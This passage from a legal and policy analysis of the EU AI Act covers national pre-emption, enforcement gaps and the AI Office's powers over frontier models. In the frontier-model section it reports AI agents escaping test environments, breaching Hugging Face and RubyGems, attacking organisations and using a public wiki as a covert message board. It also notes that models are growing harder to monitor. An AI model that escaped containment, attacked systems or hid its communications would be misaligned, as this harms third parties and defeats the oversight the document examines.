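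A duty on employers avoids that problem, because an employer in the country must follow its law even when using foreign software. The Act does not require most private employers to assess how a hiring tool affects people's rights. A member state may add this requirement if the Act displaces national rules only on the matters it governs, but not if the Act settles the whole field, including which duties employers do not have. Gill-Pedro's comparison with shop rules gives the member state some support, since the duty would concern how employers use the software and would treat domestic and foreign products alike. However, he developed the comparison for public bodies deciding for themselves, not for companies that the state forces to carry out an assessment. The Act's exception for workers might permit the duty, but it is uncertain whether job applicants count as workers.

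The last requirement is the safest because it does not single out AI. An employer who must explain every rejection has to understand what the software did, so a general hiring rule could achieve part of what the audit was meant to do.

Applicants have some protection while they wait. Employers may not discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, whatever tools they use, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before anyone looks for it. If a tool ranks women with career breaks lower, a rejected woman sees only the rejection email, not the ranking. The EU has postponed the duty to look for such patterns before a tool goes on sale, and a national rule imposing the same duty is the one most likely to fail under EU law.

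### Bans without an enforcer

The Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and in the Commission's view it covers recruitment too. A company that scored applicants' facial expressions in video interviews was therefore breaking EU law from that day, but no authority could yet fine it under the Act. The rules on fines took effect six months later, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities.

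Each member state needed at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority inspects systems and can order them off the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which relies on work by Smuha and Yeung, reports that only three of the 27 member states had named both by early 2025, months before the deadline. When the deadline passed, 14 member states had not named any authority. Even after being named, Italy's agencies waited a year for their inspection powers.

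The bans still had some force in countries without an authority. They bind companies directly, so a rejected job applicant could rely on them in a national court, and data protection authorities could act where a banned system used personal data, as almost any system that reads faces does. But few applicants will sue over an interview, and courts hear only the cases people bring, whereas an authority can demand a vendor's documents before anyone has complained. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the Act's institutions as adequately resilient because other authorities may compensate if one fails. This backup helps somewhat when a product is on sale in several countries, but much less when the problem is a local employer that no foreign inspector will visit.

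This gap arose because many member states were late in setting up the authorities the Act required, not because of pre-emption. The 2026 regulation lists the missing authorities among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, so governments that missed the deadline helped to delay protection for people in countries that had met it.

The same weakness could affect the new ban on sexual deepfake tools. The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company built both the tool and its underlying model. But many smaller "nudification" apps run on models that other companies or volunteers have released, and victims of those apps depend on a national authority.

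### One rule or 27

The case for a single EU rule is strongest for small companies. Suppose that each member state required its own bias audit for hiring software and that each audit cost €40,000. A company selling in all 27 countries would pay €1.08 million for audits. A start-up with five customers in each country would have to recover €8,000 from every customer, while a rival with 500 in each would need €80. With one audit valid everywhere, the start-up would need about €300 per customer. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general because the cost of proving compliance hardly depends on how much a company sells. Separate national rules therefore favour the largest firms, many of them American, over the European companies that governments say they want to help.

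Employers in small countries would also have fewer tools to choose from, since a vendor might accept a separate audit to sell in Germany but not in Malta or Estonia. Foreign suppliers are more likely to follow a common rule than the rule of one small country, because no large company wants to give up the whole EU market.

Companies seem to accept this reasoning even when it means more regulation. Those interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a paper with the same title as the Bertelsmann study, welcomed the Act's common framework because it gives competitors in different member states the same conditions. They did not ask for a market without rules, though interviews with interested parties are modest evidence.

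The sexual deepfake ban shows that common EU rules can be made quickly. The Commission proposed the 2026 regulation in November 2025, the Parliament and the Council added the ban during the negotiations, and the ban took effect about a year after the proposal. A national parliament might not have been faster, given the notification standstill and the likely legal challenges.

These are arguments for one rule instead of 27. But if the Act already occupies the field, companies face no AI-specific requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring software, from either the EU or the member states, between August 2024 and December 2027. Critics therefore call this deregulation, and the word fits the postponed duties better than it fits AI in general. The EU can plausibly say that spam filters need no rules, but it cannot say this of hiring software, because the Act itself classes it as high-risk.

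Defenders of the Act can reply that little was lost in practice. Italy was the first member state to pass a general AI law, and it did so after the Act, so there were not many national laws for the Act to stop. Discrimination and data protection law also remained in force. This is a fair reply, but there is no way to count the laws that governments never drafted because they expected the Act to make them pointless.

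The EU could have postponed the duties without leaving a gap if the 2026 regulation had allowed member states to apply the Act's own high-risk requirements early, within their territory and only until the common date. Companies would have faced one set of requirements with different start dates, which would have been much cheaper to comply with than 27 different sets. But without European standards, national authorities would have had to decide for themselves what an acceptable error rate was, and their answers would have differed. The EU accepted larger differences in 2015, when it gave up on a common rule for genetically modified crops. The differences over high-risk AI would have lasted only 16 months.

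## Frontier models: what the AI Office can enforce and what it cannot

When the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, it kept the original timetable for the rules on the most capable models. Those rules, in Chapter V of the Act, have applied to developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By 6 December 2026 the Office had sent companies many questions but had announced no formal evaluation, order or fine.

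### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 12 days. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission should therefore learn of most frontier models while they are still in training.

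Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because a small model that learns from the outputs of a larger one can gain many of its abilities with far less training. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to its answers to common questions. A company may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission decides.

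### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. These providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

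Article 55 does not prohibit any capability. A company may release a model that can break into corporate networks if it has assessed and sufficiently reduced the danger, but the Act does not specify what is sufficient.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that level, and send the AI Office a report by the time they release the model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

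Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Article 55 still binds companies that do not sign, and they must show in some other way that they comply.

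### Who may enforce the rules

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which it exercises through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor providers and hear complaints from companies that build on their models | The complaint must give reasons |
| 90 | Act on an alert from the Scientific Panel | The panel must suspect a concrete EU-wide risk, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk |
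| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

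Companies can also be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 94 gives them procedural rights, including a chance to respond before an order, with normally at least ten working days to do so. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts advise the Office and can alert it to dangers, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

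A national authority cannot issue any of these orders under Chapter V, so it cannot demand documents from a developer, require a test or take a model off its national market. If a German authority learns that a model is good at writing ransomware, it can ask the Commission to use its powers, provided the authority needs this for its own work under the Act, but the Commission does not have to agree. If the authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the model inside it, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Germany can also raise the matter in the AI Board, where every member state has a seat and which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model.

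### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

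After several incidents, the Office had more specific questions to ask. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this but would not say when it was filed. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the agents' activity for weeks.

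On 11 September, researchers described an attack that OpenAI agents carried out in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software. The same day, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there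 had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report covered by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. This testing is separate from an evaluation under Article 92, and Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

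Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, almost four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. It fined X two years after opening the case.

### Seven possible gaps

| Possible gap | Kind | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Duties applied before the Commission could enforce them | No enforcer | August 2025 to August 2026 |
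| Models already on the market before August 2025 | Postponed duty | Until 2 August 2027 |
| Models that a company uses only internally | No duty, with exceptions | No end date |
| Research and testing before release | No duty, though the Commission may dispute this | No end date |
| A voluntary code and no technical standards | No duty to take the Code's specific measures | Until at least 2030 |
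| Too few staff at the AI Office | No enforcer, in part | No end date |
| The Office's wider remit since the 2026 regulation | No enforcer, if the Office cannot keep up | Since July 2026 |

### The year without an enforcer

For a year, developers had duties that nobody could enforce. The Commission relied on talks with companies and planned to use alerts from its scientific experts, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The talks gave the Office information, but a company could decline to answer a question without risking a fine. The Office still describes these talks as its "first tool of choice".

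The case for delaying fines was reasonable, because the Code appeared only three weeks before the duties began, and both the AI Office and companies needed time to learn what compliance looked like. The case for delaying the power to request information is much weaker, since a company that has assessed its model's risks should be able to hand over the assessment.

The gap mattered in practice because the RubyGems attack in May 2026 and the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July, both fell within that year. In August, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

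The Commission may also find it hard to fine anyone for conduct in that year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives it five years to act. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force when an offence took place, and no fine under Article 101 was available before August 2026. A company would raise this, and the Commission's best answer would be that some failures, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after 2 August.

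Other EU law covered some risks during the year. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after its Grok tool produced sexualised images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law deals with what spreads on a platform, so it would have been little use against a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

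Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The delay matters more for models whose weights anyone can download, because people may keep using an old one for years, whereas companies often replace the models they run on their own servers.

### Models that stay inside the company

Chapter V applies to companies that place a model on the EU market. If a company builds a model into a product it sells there, the model counts as placed on the market. According to the preamble, the chapter does not cover a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

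If a Californian developer used its strongest model only to run experiments for its research team, Chapter V would not require it to assess the risk that the model might escape and attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission could rely on the preamble, which says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. That would be a weak basis for a fine, because a preamble cannot create a duty that is not in the articles.

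The research exemption raises a similar problem before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development at that stage. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), on gdpr.blog.hu, quotes a passage of the preamble that also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

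The Commission has a good argument if the model later went on sale in the EU. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a model that attacks other companies during a test is such a risk. Signatories of the Code have also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the company never released the model, the exemption probably applies. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it does not include an accidental escape.

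The Commission knew before the incidents that the exemption was unclear. In its November 2025 proposal for the amending regulation, it promised to prioritise guidance on the exemptions because companies and others had asked for it. It was thinking mainly of medicines and medical devices.

### A voluntary code and no standards

Technical standards would give companies a more certain way to show that they comply with Chapter V. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission has put off requesting them because it first wants to see how the Code works, and that companies may therefore have to wait until at least 2030.

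This is less serious than the missing standards for high-risk AI, which led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties. Article 55 applies with or without standards, and the Code is more detailed than many laws. A code may suit frontier models better than a standard, because experts can revise a code faster than standards bodies can finish a standard. Methods for testing a model that finds software flaws may be out of date within a year.

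The weakness is that a company can choose another way to comply, and the Office must then judge from scratch whether it is good enough. For example, a signatory normally has to let independent outsiders test its model, but a company that has not signed could rely on its own staff and argue that Article 55 requires no more. Article 56 lets the Commission reduce this uncertainty by approving a code and giving it general validity throughout the EU.

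Even for signatories, much depends on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026 three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing use and test results. A developer that understates its computing use can keep its model below the threshold for systemic risk.

### Staff and the wider remit

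In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit has little more than one person for each of the more than 30 providers that received requests for information in August, although only some of these companies make models with systemic risk. Pour Demain considers the planned staffing too low and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be high.

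The 2026 regulation also put the AI Office in charge of many systems that companies build on their own models. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, estimated that the Commission's proposed version of this task would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff, compared with 117 posts across the EU if the task stayed with national authorities.

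The lower figure could be a real saving, since one office does not need to build the same expertise 27 times. But the Commission had an interest in making the transfer look cheap. Both estimates cover only AI systems, so none of the 53 posts is meant for supervising models. If the Office falls behind on systems, it may have to move staff from models, or vice versa.

A good argument for the transfer is that when the same company makes a chatbot and the model behind it, a single supervisor can trace a fault from one to the other. Supervision remains split for products built on another company's model, such as a Belgian hospital assistant that runs on an American model.

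The regulation did not change the powers in Articles 91 to 93, and the detailed procedure for using them took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### A model with a "critical" cyber rating

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU that it rates "critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its own scale. OpenAI has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that both took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost with the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The test therefore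 shows what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would get less help from them.

The Office would already have some information about the model. The developer should have notified it during training, and a signatory of the Code must send it a risk report by the day of release, though the signatory may send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

| | What the Office can do | What limits it |
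|---|---|---|
| Day one | Read the first report, demand more information, and block the model at once if it appears to break the Act and the danger is urgent | Release needs no approval, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach |
| Day thirty | Read the full report, and begin an evaluation with access to the model's weights | It must consult the AI Board first, and testing may have only just begun |
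| Day ninety | Require stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It needs evidence of a serious risk, and the company can normally respond first |

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission block a model on day one. It can order interim measures before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act. If the developer had skipped its cyber tests, the Office could use this power straight away. If it had tested thoroughly, published the alarming result and added safeguards, the Office would first have to show that the safeguards were too weak. A company might also challenge the power itself, because it appears in a procedural regulation adopted by the Commission, while the Act does not mention interim measures against models. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already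 lets it restrict a model.

A developer that rates its own model critical can hardly deny that there is a systemic risk to investigate, so the Office can justify an evaluation without waiting for an alert. This gives companies a reason to underrate their models. Fines for misleading answers reduce that incentive, but it is hard to prove that a company did so on purpose.

By day thirty the Office could have strong access, because the regulation lets it ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including the weights and the servers, and require the developer to stop recording what the evaluators do. The Office can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly as outside experts, without a call for applicants. Each expert must be independent of the developer, and the Commission looks at any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out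 some of the most qualified people, because many specialists in testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

The Office could not realistically order a developer to strengthen safeguards before day ninety, because it first needs an evaluation that gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern. A fine would take longer, since the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. If the developer offered to fix the problem, the Commission could make the developer's promises binding and close the matter, which would often be the fastest solution.

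The Office's record so far suggests a slower timetable. It sent its first requests on 24 August, and 104 days later it had not opened a formal case. It might move faster on a critical model, since its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned past incidents rather than a new release. On current evidence, though, the Office would probably spend most of the ninety days asking questions.

An order to withdraw the model would also have limited effect. It would stop sales in the EU, but a criminal outside the EU could still use the model against a bank in Vienna, while the bank could no longer use it to find its own weak points. If the developer had published the weights, a recall would not delete copies already downloaded. For cyber risks, an order to add safeguards everywhere would protect Europeans better than a withdrawal from the EU, but the company might comply only in Europe. Member states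 could still use some national powers, such as criminal law.

### Whether national rules would have closed the gaps

The case against national rules for frontier models rests on expertise and leverage. Few governments employ people who can test such a model, and many were late with much simpler tasks. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for AI supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. The Commission's estimate of 117 national posts comes to about four per country, too few to examine a frontier model.

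Small countries have even less leverage. A developer could skip their market rather than run an extra cyber test, and the country-of-origin rule would protect many online services based in other member states from their rules.

California and New York provide the best evidence for the opposing view. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could begin enforcement. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

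California's law also covers unreleased models, which mostly fall outside the EU's rules in Chapter V. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The Californian law is weaker in other respects. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The law gives California no power to test a model or take it off the market. A member state that copied the law in 2025 would have got reports a few months before the AI Office could demand them, but it could not have stopped a release.

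California and New York are also poor examples for small countries. California has a larger economy than any EU member state except Germany, and New York's is about the size of Italy's. Above all, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, so they cannot avoid its law by withdrawing a product. France, home of the model developer Mistral, comes closest to this position in the EU.

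A French law could therefore have required Mistral to report on its internal models, if EU law had permitted it, but it could not have covered the American companies' internal models. National rules could have done more about the year without an enforcer. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their EU headquarters, could have empowered an authority to demand documents from August 2025. For that year, Ireland would have needed lawyers and a few engineers rather than a full testing laboratory, but it would have risked a dispute with the Commission over whether Chapter V left it any power to act.

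National rules would probably have made the staff shortages and lack of standards worse, by spreading a small number of specialists over 27 authorities and producing several versions of the same test. The EU could follow California and require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to report also on the models it uses only internally. It could back this duty with access to the whole EU market. California's own summaries go to a state emergency office that has no duty to share them with the EU.

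## What member states can still do

A member state can sometimes act against an AI company without a new law. On 30 March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its service and restored access within a month.

### ChatGPT in Italy

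The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a national authority temporarily or permanently restrict or ban the processing of personal data. Because it was enforcing an EU regulation rather than making an Italian rule, pre-emption did not prevent it from acting and it had no draft to notify. OpenAI had no recognised EU headquarters at the time, so each national authority could act on its own territory.

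The Garante's investigation of ChatGPT followed heavy media coverage and a leak of users' data and chats, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data and had no valid legal ground for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13.

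Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven of them. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people in Italy object to this even if they had never used ChatGPT, and let people have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. The seventh condition was an age gate, but it relied on the age that users declared, so a child could pass it by lying. OpenAI had another month to submit a plan for real age verification.

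ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. According to DW, the Garante said that it came back with more transparency and rights for European users, so an order limited to Italy had also improved the service elsewhere. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers' output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while more people used tools for bypassing such blocks.

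### A fine annulled

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the leak and failing to run an information campaign the regulator had ordered in 2023. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the case belonged to Ireland, because the authority where a company has its EU headquarters normally takes the lead under the GDPR. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish company in February 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Dublin. The court replied that competence depends on the situation when an authority takes its final decision, because otherwise a court would have to examine the breaches before it knew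 who could judge them.

The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* objects that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody could punish it. This worry is serious but may prove unfounded. A 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, assumes that a new lead authority takes over and continues pending cases.

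If Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wanted to stop ChatGPT again, it would normally have to go through its Irish counterpart. Article 66 of the GDPR still allows urgent national measures for up to three months, which would have been long enough for the Garante's 2023 block.

### DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. It asked for information on 28 January. The next day, the two companies behind the service answered that the GDPR did not apply to them, that they had no plans to enter the Italian market and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned them from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its reasons included the storage of data in China and an English-only privacy policy.

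DeepSeek obeyed only in part. Its website still worked in Italy, as did the app for anyone who had already installed it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. She decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore. Google refused to remove the app, and Apple had not replied by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

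Consumer law achieved more. In December 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek to warn users more clearly that its answers may be false, and gave it 90 days to carry them out. DeepSeek made these commitments even though it had told the Garante that it was not on the Italian market. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports that Mistral followed in February 2026 and promised a permanent banner below the chat box.

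Neither route deals with dangerous capabilities. None of the nine conditions for ChatGPT concerned what the model could do. A company could meet them all and still release a model that writes working ransomware, since writing ransomware need not involve personal data. A data protection authority could stop such a model only if the company had also mishandled data, and a consumer authority only if the company had misled its customers.

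### Workers and facial recognition

In *The AI Act*, Zenner (2024) counted 88 responsibilities that the Act gives member states. Most are tasks such as naming authorities and registering documents. The Act most clearly permits stricter national rules where they concern workers or facial recognition.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national rules and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Spain has had such a rule since 2021, before the Act existed. Every company with a works council must tell it which parameters and rules govern any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. A works council in a warehouse can therefore find out whether the scheduling software marks down people who take sick leave, and bargain over it.

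Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Spain can require a warehouse to disclose how its scheduling tool ranks staff, but the article does not clearly allow Spain to make the vendor build the tool differently.

Police may identify people in real time in public places only where national law allows it, so a country that passes no such law keeps a complete ban. A country that does allow it can set stricter conditions under Article 5(5). Article 26(10) also permits stricter national laws on searches of recorded footage. For example, a parliament could require a judge's approval before every search. The EU's own safeguards for these searches do not apply until December 2027, so national law is especially useful until then.

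Italy used its freedom both to restrict facial recognition and to allow it. From 2021 until the end of 2025 it suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, except for some police uses, and in 2026 it authorised live identification by the police.

### National security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' national security powers untouched, reflecting Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to them. It also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The exclusion covers a target-recognition system for the French army, but not a chatbot that both soldiers and the public use.

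The Court of Justice has made it difficult for a government to require tests of frontier models on national security grounds. France had required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications and to run algorithms over connection data to look for terrorist threats. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it protects national security. The EU's ePrivacy rules cover duties that the state places on private companies, though not what intelligence services do themselves.

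Austria lost a similar argument in 2018. It had awarded the printing of passports to one company without a tender, arguing that the documents needed protection. The Court held that Austria had to prove that a tender with confidentiality conditions could not have protected them, and that it had not done so.

In the French case, the Court accepted automated analysis of everyone's connection data, but only for a strictly limited time, with independent review, and when the state faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. By analogy, a temporary order against one model in response to a specific threat would be easier to defend than a permanent testing law. The analogy is untested, and the AI Act adds an obstacle that France did not face, because it reserves supervision of models to the Commission.

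A state avoids this problem when its own services do the work. An intelligence agency can buy access to a model, test whether it could break into the control systems of the country's waterworks, and warn the operators.

### Criminal law

Article 83 TFEU lets the EU set minimum rules on certain serious cross-border crimes, including computer crime. National parliaments can usually go beyond these minimum rules. Member states can also prosecute people who break the EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools, but according to the preamble to the EU's 2026 regulation, they must respect the rule against punishing the same offence twice.

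German law shows how hard it is to apply criminal law to a general-purpose model. Since 2007 it has been a crime to make or supply software whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security specialists feared that this would cover their own testing tools, which attackers also use. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that a program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime. A tool sold for generating ransomware would therefore be covered, but a model that can write ransomware and mostly helps people repair their code would not.

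The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional break-ins. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network during a test that went wrong, a prosecutor may find that nobody intended it. The directive sets only minimum rules, so a member state could also criminalise break-ins caused by gross negligence. Italy has taken a step towards this with its new offence of using high-risk AI without adequate safeguards.

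A state cannot, however, use criminal law to enforce a rule that EU law forbids. In 2011 the Court held that Italy could not imprison migrants merely for ignoring an order to leave, because prison would delay the EU procedure for returning them. Likewise, if the AI Act rules out a national test for models, a state cannot imprison a developer for skipping it.

### The state as a customer

A ministry can choose not to buy AI. If it does buy, the EU's 2014 procurement directive lets it set requirements, as long as they relate to the contract and treat suppliers from all member states equally. Italy's preference for data centres on its own territory is therefore open to challenge.

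Amsterdam wrote standard contract clauses for algorithmic systems that oblige suppliers to explain how a system works and to allow audits. Using such clauses, a city that buys software to detect benefit fraud in 2027 can demand the risk assessment and documentation that the AI Act will require only from December of that year. The supplier has little ground for complaint, since it can decline to bid. The clauses bind only the parties to the contract, so a private lender that buys a similar tool has to negotiate its own terms.

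Governments can also ban their officials from using a product. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek in its public administration after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. The ban protected far fewer people than the Garante had tried to protect, but the government controls its officials' devices and could enforce it without DeepSeek's cooperation.

### Cybersecurity law above the EU floor

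NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers organisations such as hospitals, electricity grid operators, water suppliers and public administrations. They must manage cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Article 5 lets member states set stricter requirements.

Since May 2023, Germany has required operators of critical infrastructure to run systems that detect attacks. A member state could add AI rules in the same way. For example, it could require hospitals to keep AI agents away from ventilator controls, or to install urgent security updates within 48 hours because AI models now find flaws so quickly.

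These duties fall on the possible victims of an attack rather than on the model's developer, which is their main weakness but also why they are legally safe. A national rule requiring developers to sell only harmless agents would conflict with the AI Act. From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will also limit the security requirements states can set for software and connected devices, although they can still add requirements for products they buy or use for specific purposes.

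Cybersecurity agencies can also warn the public. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German agency BSI advised against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky challenged the warning in court and lost within weeks. A warning places no duty on anyone and requires no standstill period, but the agency must have good evidence. In 2007 the Court of Justice held that a Finnish official's public statements about the danger of certain Italian car lifts could breach EU law if they counted as statements by the state.

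### Taking a risky system off the market

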